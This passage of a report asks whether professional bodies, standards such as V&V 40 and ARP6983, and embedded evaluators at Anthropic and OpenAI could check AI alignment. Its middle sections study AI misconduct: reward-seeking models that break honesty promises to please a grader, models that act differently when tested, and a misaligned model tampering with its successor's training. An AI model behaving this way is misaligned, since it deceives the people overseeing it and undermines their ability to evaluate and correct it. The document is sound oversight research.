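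The engineer gives the client's information to an open-source AI program, which drafts the report. The engineer checks the main facts against journal articles, searches online for copied phrases, rewrites a little, and seals the draft. For the plans, the engineer uses a new AI drafting tool they have never used before, and reviews the result only superficially. The client thinks the report reads as if two people wrote it but is otherwise satisfied. But the plans have misaligned dimensions and lack safety features that local regulations require. The engineer has not mentioned using AI for either job.

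The Board answered three questions:

| Question | Finding | Main reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Was it ethical to use AI for the report? | Partly | The engineer was competent and checked the text thoroughly, but shared the client's information without permission and left out required citations |
| Was it ethical to use AI for the plans? | The tool was acceptable, but its use here was not | The engineer did not keep responsible charge before sealing the plans |
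| Did the engineer have to disclose the use of AI? | No, unless the contract required it | No universal guideline requires disclosure, though openness is better when AI does much of the work |

The Board compared AI with an engineering intern. An engineer who gives an intern a problem should set the guidelines and constraints first, then question the answer until it makes sense. The Board said technical work by AI needs at least as much scrutiny as work by people.

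The comparison with an intern is more helpful for the report than for the plans. An engineer learns over time what a particular intern gets wrong, and an intern who is unsure can say so. A new drafting tool may produce a neat drawing with no sign that a safety feature is missing. The engineer in the case was competent to design the system, but that did not prevent the omissions. A reviewer has to know what should be there, as with the legal research tools that missed relevant laws. A checklist of local requirements might have helped more than a closer look at the drawings.

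Two parts of the Board's reasoning are weak. The Board said that uploading the client's data to an "open-source interface" was tantamount to making it public, but that depends on where the data goes. Anyone can run open-source software on their own computer without sending data anywhere, while a closed commercial chatbot may keep what users type. The Board also wrote in its discussion that AI had shaped the work enough to warrant disclosure under the code, then concluded that the engineer had no duty to disclose it.

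It is harder to say whether an engineer could ever seal a design that AI had mostly produced. In NSPE's *Responsible Charge and Sealing Drawings*, a public agency had made all the design decisions and hired a firm to draw them up. The Board said the firm's engineer should not seal the drawings, even after reviewing them. The same reasoning suggests that if software makes the decisions, a careful check afterwards is not enough. But the agency had withheld the data needed to check its design, and an engineer using AI normally has that data. The Board will probably have to decide how much of a design an engineer must personally work out, because AI tools are likely to produce complete designs that pass most checks.

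### What other engineering bodies have said

The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) adopted its AI policy in July 2024. *Policy Statement 573* (ASCE, 2024) says that AI can make civil engineering more efficient and sustainable, but that the civil engineer must remain responsible for projects and public safety. It also says that AI cannot be held accountable and cannot replace a licensed engineer's judgement. The claim about accountability is a legal one and could stay true however good AI becomes, but the claim about judgement depends on how well AI performs, and ASCE gives no evidence for it. In March 2025, ASCE's magazine warned that relying too much on AI may tempt engineers to work beyond their competence, which it treated as a matter of ethics as well as good business (ASCE, 2025).

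State boards have mostly applied their existing rules to AI. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors called AI an acceptable tool in its *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024). The board had received many questions about AI but decided it needed no new rules. Licensees must review AI output, use AI only in fields they already know, and find out what happens to their clients' data. These duties closely resemble those in the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512. In October 2025, the national council of licensing boards reported that it had adopted its own position statement on responsible use of AI in engineering and surveying (NCEES, 2025).

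European bodies take a similar position. Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) says that engineers remain responsible for the final decision and must hold AI-assisted work to the usual ethical and safety standards. In Britain, the Engineering Council and the Royal Academy of Engineering updated their joint ethical principles in February 2026 to reflect changes in technology (Engineering Council, 2026). ICE's *Ethical principles for the engineering profession* lists five principles, one of which is now responsibility for the future of technology, society and the environment. British engineers don't generally need a licence or a seal, so a professional body can remove someone from its register but usually can't stop that person from practising.

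The Engineering Council's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Working Group Close-out Report and Recommendations* (2025) also supports appropriate use of AI in the Council's own registration process, both by applicants and by the institutions that handle their applications. This is a bold step because the Council's register is supposed to show who is competent, and a well-written application is now weaker evidence of competence than it used to be.

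Some engineering bodies want authority over the people who build AI. NSPE says that anyone who designs, develops or oversees AI with a direct impact on public safety should meet the licensure standards that apply to professional engineers. BCS, the British computing society, wants AI professionals to register, according to the Engineering Council's *Engage newsletter* (2026). In Abbott's terms, both proposals are claims to new jurisdiction, and both bodies could gain members. But licensing would also fill a gap by giving a board someone to discipline when an AI product fails. It would work less well if hundreds of people had built the system and none of them could explain its behaviour.

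None of these bodies specifies which products engineers may use or what error rate would disqualify one. Engineers turn to technical standards for that kind of detail.

### V&V 40: more risk, more evidence

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40 in 2018. The two Vs stand for verification, which checks that a program solves its equations correctly, and validation, which checks that the equations describe reality. Verification would have found no error at Hartford, but validating the model against the measured sag might have saved the roof.

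V&V 40 covers computer models of medical devices. A team first states the question it wants to answer and exactly how it will use the model. It then rates the risk of relying on the model by how much the model influences the decision and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. The higher the risk, the more evidence the team needs. The standard lists 13 factors to consider, such as errors in the inputs and how closely the test conditions match the intended use.

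Suppose a company makes titanium plates that hold broken shinbones together, and has a model that predicts the stress in a plate when the patient walks. The model could serve three purposes:

| Use | Influence | Harm if wrong | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick the weakest of ten sizes for a laboratory test | Medium, because the test follows | A second operation | Proof that the model ranks the sizes correctly |
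| Replace the laboratory test | High | A second operation | Close agreement with measured stresses |
| Replace the test for a part inside the heart | High | Possibly death | Closer agreement, over more samples and conditions |

For the second use, suppose the metal can withstand 500 megapascals (a unit of stress) indefinitely and the model predicts a peak of 400. The company compares the model with measurements on real plates:

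True stress up to 10% above prediction: 400 × 1.10 = 440 (safe)
True stress up to 30% above prediction: 400 × 1.30 = 520 (may break)

A model with 30% errors can't replace the test, but it could still pick the weakest of the ten sizes if its errors were similar for all of them. A single accuracy score wouldn't show that the model is good enough for one purpose and not the other.

V&V 40 sets no universal pass mark, so the team must justify its own. A company that wants to do less testing has a reason to play down the model's influence, for instance by saying an engineer makes the final decision. If the engineer nearly always accepts the model's answer, the model's influence is high regardless of the written procedure. The FDA can challenge a claim of low influence when it reviews a device.

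In draft guidance published in January 2025, the FDA applied the idea to AI used to support decisions about drugs, rating a model's risk by the same two factors. This approach would also suit engineering AI, since a chatbot that suggests a report title needs far less evidence than one that chooses the size of a beam.

### Machine learning in aircraft

Aviation engineers grade software from A to E by how much harm its failure could do. A failure at level A could destroy the aircraft, one at level C could seriously increase the crew's workload, and one at level E would not affect safety. The more harm a failure could do, the more checks the developer must complete.

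Those checks don't work well for machine learning. Developers of conventional software trace each piece of code to a written requirement and show that their tests exercise all the code. A neural network's behaviour comes from its training data, and its millions of numbers do not correspond to separate requirements. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that almost any input exercises the whole network, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage and prove very little.

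SAE International, an engineering society, and EUROCAE, a European body that writes aviation standards, formed a joint committee in 2019 to fill this gap. Their standard has two names, ARP6983 and ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the seventh draft, shows that the first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they go into service, and only up to level C. Those limits would exclude a model that keeps learning in flight, and probably today's chatbots.

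For the models it does cover, the draft has developers carry out these main steps, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues:

- Define what the machine-learning component must do, and check that these requirements are complete and correct.
- Set quality criteria for the data, and divide it into sets for training, validation and testing.
- Verify the data and the trained model against their requirements, and look for errors.
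- Show that the model still performs as it did in training once it runs on the aircraft's own, less powerful computer.
- Assess the safety of the whole system, including the conventional parts around the model.

This is far more specific than anything in the ethics opinions. Under the radiologists' approach, each hospital does its own acceptance testing, whereas here an aircraft maker would have to produce the evidence before any airline could use the system.

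The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is concerned that the draft focuses too much on how developers build the model and too little on testing the finished product. It wants evidence about the deployed model, such as its expected error, how much its output changes when the input changes slightly, and whether the data covers all valid inputs. The concern is reasonable because a developer can follow every step and still end up with a poor model.

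But testing alone cannot settle the matter for the most critical systems. Regulators generally expect failures of the level C kind on a large aircraft no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, and catastrophic ones no more than once in a billion. With no failures observed, it takes about three times that many representative hours to show at 95% confidence that the rate is low enough:

Level C: 3 × 100,000 = 300,000 hours
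Level A: 3 × 1 billion = 3 billion hours

Simulation could supply the first figure if it were realistic enough. Nobody can fly or convincingly simulate the second, so regulators have to rely partly on how the developer built the system. They don't yet agree on what development process is good enough for machine learning, so the limit at level C is sensible.

The standard is late. SAE's first ballot, which closed in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives a later target, the third quarter of 2026. EUROCAE's committee page, *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. It also lists the committee's next meeting on 7 December 2026 and a companion document on use cases, targeted for June 2027.

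The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has already cited the draft in its proposed rules on AI assurance. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the agency was moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation. In the United States, the FAA and Collins Aerospace agreed on how to certify a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes. They chose it because the pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion, which keeps the stakes low. The network still had to meet the same safety standard as conventional software at its level.

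Much of the standard's force comes from the regulators. Once the FAA and EASA accept it as a way to show compliance, companies have a strong reason to follow it. The regulators can also ground an aircraft that turns out to be unsafe. The committee's two chairs come from Airbus and Thales, which make aircraft and aircraft electronics. Such companies have the necessary expertise, but they can also afford a demanding process more easily than a small competitor can.

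### IEEE's certificate for AI ethics

IEEE, a large international society of electrical and electronics engineers, comes closest to offering a product seal for AI. Its CertifAIEd programme certifies that an AI product meets IEEE's criteria in up to four areas: transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. IEEE also offers a separate certificate to individuals who have trained in assessing AI ethics.

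A company that wants the mark first works out which ethical risks apply to its product. An assessor trained and authorised by IEEE then examines the company's evidence, such as its policies, records and tests for bias. If the product meets the criteria, IEEE issues the mark. The company pays for the assessment and the certification, and IEEE also earns money from training.

IEEE's programme requires an assessment, which the American Medical Association's deal with Sunbeam did not, but an assessor who depends on companies for work has a reason not to be too strict. IEEE could ease this worry by publishing how many applicants fail, but it does not seem to do so.

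The CertifAIEd mark is useful evidence about how a company manages ethical risks, but a hospital or an engineering firm would need separate evidence that the product works. For example, a company could have excellent records of who is accountable for its cancer-detection software, and the software could still miss cancers.

### When insiders used a standard against a competitor

A body that judges products can do a lot of damage if its judges have something to gain, as ASME found in a case about its boiler code. The code requires a device that shuts off the fuel when the water gets too low. In the 1960s, a small company, Hydrolevel, began selling one with a time delay, and in early 1971 it won a large customer from McDonnell & Miller, which dominated the market.

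A vice president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped plan a letter asking ASME whether a cut-off with a time delay met the code. ASME's staff passed the letter to the chairman, who drafted the reply. The reply suggested that such devices were unsafe, and ASME sent it on its letterhead. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople then used it to warn customers against Hydrolevel's product.

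Hydrolevel sued under antitrust law. McDonnell & Miller settled for $750,000, but ASME fought the case to the Supreme Court and lost 6–3 in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982). ASME argued that it had not approved the scheme and had gained nothing from it. The Court held it liable anyway, because the volunteers had acted with its apparent authority and customers had trusted the reply for that reason. It also reasoned that ASME was best placed to prevent such abuse and that liability would give it a reason to do so.

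*Hydrolevel* applies to private societies with no government power, while the later Dental Board ruling limited the immunity of state boards run by practitioners. In 2004 Congress allowed standards bodies that notify the government of their work to limit their liability to actual rather than triple damages. Companies that help write the standards do not get this protection.

The decision probably makes societies more careful about judging individual products, and it gives them a good reason to keep competitors out of decisions about each other. Keeping them out is hard for AI, because many of the people who understand a new system well enough to judge it work for its maker or a rival. ASME's reply about the fuel cut-off came from one volunteer with a stake in the answer. The scheme would have been much harder to carry out if the rules had required several people without a stake to approve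 every such reply and the society to publish it.

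## Could professional endorsement serve as an alignment checkpoint?

Professional bodies could contribute a lot to an alignment checkpoint, but none of them could run one alone. Each comes close to one or two of the five requirements for a checkpoint and falls well short on the rest:

| Requirement | Closest example from a professional body or panel | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant tests | V&V 40, which asks for more evidence when more is at stake | A test of why a system behaves well |
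| Independent judges | The *BMJ* panel on polyp software, whose members had no relevant interests | Access to the systems themselves |
| Power to stop | Hospital AI groups that can take software offline | Any effect beyond that hospital |
| Rechecking after changes | The Assess-AI registry | A measure of accuracy that does not depend on the radiologist's report |
| Coverage | Bar associations' ethics opinions, which apply to every generative AI tool | Any testing of those tools |

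There is a tradeoff between coverage and testing, since an ethics committee can cover every chatbot because it tests none of them. The closest thing to a full checkpoint in these cases came from the FDA, not a professional body. The FDA required Sedasys to pass two studies before it could work without an anesthesia professional nearby.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Accuracy is how often a system gives the right output on a set of test cases. Alignment also depends on what the system will do in other cases, including those nobody checks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a program that seemed to detect pneumonia but had learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray. Such a program can score well until someone uses it at a new hospital.

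Hospitals can catch that kind of shortcut by testing the program on their own scans. Polyp detectors, eye screening systems and older document review software can all learn shortcuts, but they have no information about who is scoring them. Large language models do have such information, because their training data includes a lot of text about how companies train and test AI, and they can reason about what a tester is looking for.

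Developers train many AI models partly by reinforcement learning. A grader, usually another program, scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model may learn to do what the developer wanted, or to work out what the grader rewards and do that. These lead to different behaviour when the grader makes a mistake or when there is no grader.

A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the AI safety lab Apollo Research, gives this as one reason outsiders need to see more than the finished model. Updates add to the problem, because a new version may have had more reinforcement learning than the one a panel assessed.

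### An experiment on pleasing the grader

Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, wanted to measure how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't show this, since a model that pleases the grader and a model that serves the user act identically whenever the grader rewards what the user wants. The researchers therefore created a conflict:

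1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, about a fictional world. In it, the grader prefers one behaviour, and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared their behaviour. A model that follows the grader will behave one way in the first copy and the opposite way in the second.

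The swap is important because if the documents had described only the grader's preference, a helpful model might have assumed that users shared it. The researchers used training instead of simply stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model may treat a stated preference as a test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in one example and wrote its code the way users wanted.

Most of the conflicts were about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, where neither choice is better. To check the method, the researchers trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

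They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader on average. When the conflict was between two other parties, little changed.

The most striking result came from a task in which the model had to either keep a promise of honesty or break it to finish the job:

| What the documents described | Promises broken, earlier version | Promises broken, later version |
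| --- | --- | --- |
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership prefers honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers finishing the task | 24% | 9% |
| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

Someone who tested only the later version trained on the second set of documents would have found it honest 91% of the time, even though its honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded.

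The two versions are harder to compare than they appear in the table. The later version broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it saw any documents, so its behaviour changed because it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. In the earlier version, both sets of documents made broken promises much rarer, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so often.

In another experiment, the researchers used gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download. The original model shifted towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, while a version that others had trained to cheat on coding tests shifted by 86.

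The o3 versions had no safety training, unlike the product OpenAI sold, and nearly all the tasks involved code. The study is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce this behaviour, but weak evidence of how common it is in the chatbots that doctors and lawyers use. If anything, OpenAI's part in the research makes the result more credible, because the result reflects badly on the company's training.

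### What a guideline panel would notice

Suppose a company trains an AI system to write hospital discharge summaries, and its grader gives higher scores to summaries that look complete. The system learns to write "lungs clear" even when nobody listened to the patient's lungs. A panel would discover this if a trial compared the summaries with recordings of the examinations. The panel could then recommend against the system without knowing why the error occurred.

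If the trials had measured only how much doctors liked the summaries, a GRADE panel would rate the evidence down, because satisfaction is a surrogate outcome. The panel would know that the trials had left something important untested, but not that the system was inventing findings. It would also notice if the maker had paid for every trial, or if all the trials had used an old version of the system.

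Professional endorsement would probably miss a system that writes honest summaries during trials but invents findings in routine use, when a busy doctor may not check its outputs as closely as researchers do. Under GRADE, a panel could rate down the trial evidence for indirectness, because it comes from supervised use and the system would be used unsupervised. But the panel would have no basis for deciding whether to rate the evidence down by one level or three, and would have to treat aligned and misaligned chatbots the same way.

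To tell them apart, the panel would need a method like that of Højmark and colleagues, which requires copies of the model and the ability to retrain them. A medical society could pay a laboratory to do this with gpt-oss-120b. For most of the leading commercial models, the society would need the developer's help.

### One model in many professions

Guideline panels judge a particular kind of tool for a particular use, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, including drafting discharge summaries, legal motions and groundwater reports. If three professions each reviewed 20 uses of a model that changed four times a year, they would need 240 reviews a year. The American Gastroenterological Association planned to take one to two years to update a single guideline.

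Much of this work would be duplicated. One specialised team could test once per version whether a model tells the truth when nobody is checking, because that depends mostly on the model. Doctors should check whether a discharge summary omits a drug allergy. This suggests that technical evaluators should test the model's general behaviour, and professional bodies should test how it performs in their own field.

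Each endorsement would then have to state exactly what it covers, because a chatbot that can only answer questions is a different product from the same model with access to a hospital's prescribing system. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says outside evaluations should disclose the system tested, the tools it could use and the methods used to bring out its abilities.

Professional bodies would still miss the systems that developers use only internally, because no doctor or lawyer outside the company would have used them. According to Apollo Research, some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use, long before release, for example if a misaligned model tampered with the training of its successor.

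### Arguments for and against professional bodies

Professional bodies have expertise that AI companies need. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company asked specialists to try their own biological scenarios on its models and to score how much the models would help an expert or a novice. Specialists could also help with training. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model that seeks reward will pursue what looks correct over what is correct if its grader is flawed. An experienced nephrologist is harder to fool about kidneys than a general-purpose grading program. But a model can learn to score well even with an excellent grader and still behave badly when nobody is grading.

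Members also see how AI behaves in ordinary work. If a model behaves well only under test conditions, the difference should appear there, so members' reports could be more revealing than another benchmark. But these reports are hard to get, because many failures look like normal software errors, and a lawyer who reports a case the AI invented may be admitting that she didn't check it.

Licensing boards can discipline professionals who neglect their duties to patients and clients, which gives doctors and engineers a personal reason to refuse a doubtful tool. But this does little to change the tool. When AI models invented court decisions, judges fined the lawyers and not the developers.

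The main argument against professional bodies is self-interest, which is harder to control when they assess alignment than when they assess accuracy. A company can run a trial to show that its software is accurate, but it has no accepted way to prove alignment, so a profession could demand that proof to keep out competing software indefinitely. Panels can reduce this risk by including patients and methodologists, publishing their votes and stating in advance what evidence would change their minds. Excluding professional bodies would not leave the decision to neutral judges, because AI companies and the auditors they pay have interests too.

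Slow revision of endorsements is easier to fix. A body could decide in advance that its endorsement will lapse unless specified tests are repeated within a month of each new version's release, so no committee would need to meet. The rule would work only if someone could run the tests that quickly, which is another reason to leave tests of general behaviour to specialised evaluators.

Professional bodies have no authority over developers, but their members are valuable customers. If hospitals and law firms bought only models that had passed an outside audit, developers would have a strong reason to agree to one. An organised refusal to buy could bring an antitrust suit, like the one the American Society of Mechanical Engineers faced after its volunteers harmed a competitor. Having legislators make the audit a condition of purchase would be safer, as Congress did when it required mammography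 clinics to be accredited. Even then, a developer that earned most of its money elsewhere might accept losing these customers.

### Inspectors inside the AI companies

Outside evaluators are now getting some of the access that professional bodies lack. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given "employee-like" access to staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can redact some information from METR's reports but can't veto them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes older terms under which Anthropic could have blocked that review entirely, though it made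 no redactions.

METR published its first results under the new arrangement in November. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and had interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

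METR also reviewed Anthropic's account of the risk that AI could speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A panel reading published studies could hardly have reached that conclusion. METR could publish its disagreement but could not make Anthropic act on it.

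Readers also have to take much of METR's work on trust. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could share its main conclusions and describe what was missing.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. An accountant with similar ties would probably have to step aside from an audit. METR's willingness to disagree in public somewhat weakens the concern about social ties, and a METR funding update reports about $71 million in new commitments, which could pay for more staff. Neither changes Anthropic's ability to withdraw METR's authority.

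OpenAI's arrangement, announced in November, is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models try to subvert human control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
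- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers.

Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce accepts no payment and can publish which requests OpenAI refused.

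Critics also objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. The terms are still better than the contract terms OpenAI published in 2025, which required OpenAI's written approval for assessors' publications.

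The most serious restriction is that Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will see those results in Transluce's full report, but professional bodies and the rest of the public will not.

Government plans would extend inspection to more companies. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments described in *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). A Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls the accord "nonbinding". The White House is considering whether to give it legal force, according to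 Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large developers of frontier AI to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A company could release several models between audits.

| Arrangement | Access | Independence | Power to stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
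| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like | Unpaid; Anthropic can redact but not veto | None |
| OpenAI's assessors | Selected models, records and staff | OpenAI can request redactions and, at least for Transluce, approves staff | None, though Transluce can take concerns to a board committee |
| Auditors under the accord | Terms not yet public | Each company hires its own | None in law |
| Illinois audits | Once a year, from 2028 | Required by law | An audit is not an order; the state would have to act |
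| A guideline panel | Published studies | No payment from developers, but members' own work may be at stake | Can withdraw its advice |

The embedded evaluators have much better access than a guideline panel but no more power to stop a model. The Illinois audits look more durable than the others because a company can't cancel them when it dislikes the result.

One clear advantage of guideline panels is that anyone can read their evidence. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), by a researcher at METR, argues that AI companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify, and that investigators should first produce and publish much more evidence. The three polyp panels disagreed, but a reader could see exactly where and why. If METR and another evaluator disagreed about Anthropic, most readers could not tell who was right.

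### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed combining private expertise with public authority. The government would set outcomes, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would check their results and revoke the licences of those that failed.

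Private regulators could pay enough to hire good engineers, and they could change their tests without waiting for a new law. But developers might choose the most lenient regulator. A similar problem has arisen in European medicine, where manufacturers choose and pay the private organisations that certify their devices. One such organisation, TÜV Rheinland, certified the quality system of PIP, a French company that was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone.

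Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by judging regulators on outcomes. That should work for frequent, visible failures, such as wrong drug doses. It would work much less well for alignment, because a lenient regulator and a strict one could both report no disasters for years. The government would also have to inspect how each regulator tests models, so it would need its own technical experts.

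A professional body would contribute most by defining the outcomes in its field. Cardiologists, for example, know which errors in a treatment plan are dangerous and which are minor. The body could also advise members to use only models overseen by a licensed regulator. It should not own the regulator, because it would then decide whether to admit its members' competitors, a conflict of interest that led to an antitrust case against North Carolina's dental board.

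### Accredited auditors

Accountants offer another model. American accountants largely policed their own audits of public companies until the Enron scandal. In 2002 Congress created a separate board to register and inspect the firms that do these audits. Congress also barred the firms from selling many other services to their audit clients, and required them to change the lead partner on each client's audit every five years. Comparable rules for AI auditors would address some of Gyges's objections, though strict limits on social ties might disqualify many of the few people able to do the work.

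AI evaluators have started to write rules for themselves. Transluce will use AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, to report the conditions under which it works at OpenAI. A voluntary standard lets readers compare audits, but companies can still hire evaluators who ignore it.

Professional bodies would have a different role in accreditation. They could help examine auditors who claim to understand medicine, law or engineering, and lend members to audit teams. They could also write secret test cases. Developers can't train a model on cases they have never seen, so good results on these would be more convincing than good results on a public benchmark. A model might still recognise that it was being tested, so auditors would also need records of how people use it in practice.

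### Shared incident registries

Since 1976, NASA has collected such records for aviation through a confidential system to which pilots and air traffic controllers report safety problems. Someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty from the Federal Aviation Administration, and NASA removes names before it shares what it learns.

Pooling AI incidents would help for the same reason as in Assess-AI, because one site sees too few errors to notice a pattern. Suppose a model invents a test result once in 20,000 uses:

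One clinic, 500 uses a month: one invented result every 40 months
2,000 such clinics, 1,000,000 uses a month: 50 invented results a month
If staff notice and report one in ten: 5 reports a month

A registry would have a pattern within weeks, and it could check whether the reports began with a particular version.

The registry should cover several professions. If a model invents a test result for a doctor, a court decision for a lawyer and a soil measurement for an engineer, three separate registries would each record a minor problem. With a shared registry, reviewers might notice that the model makes up evidence whenever a document looks incomplete without it, as one would expect if its training had rewarded convincing answers without checking them carefully.

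This design requires the most of professional bodies, and they could probably start it soonest. They would have to make reporting a professional duty, protect members who report honest mistakes, and agree on a common form for recording the model, its version and the tools it could use. Licensing boards would also have to accept the protection, or lawyers and doctors would have good reason not to report. Developers would need to supply version histories and answer reports by a deadline, and a regulator would need the power to suspend a version if its developer did not.
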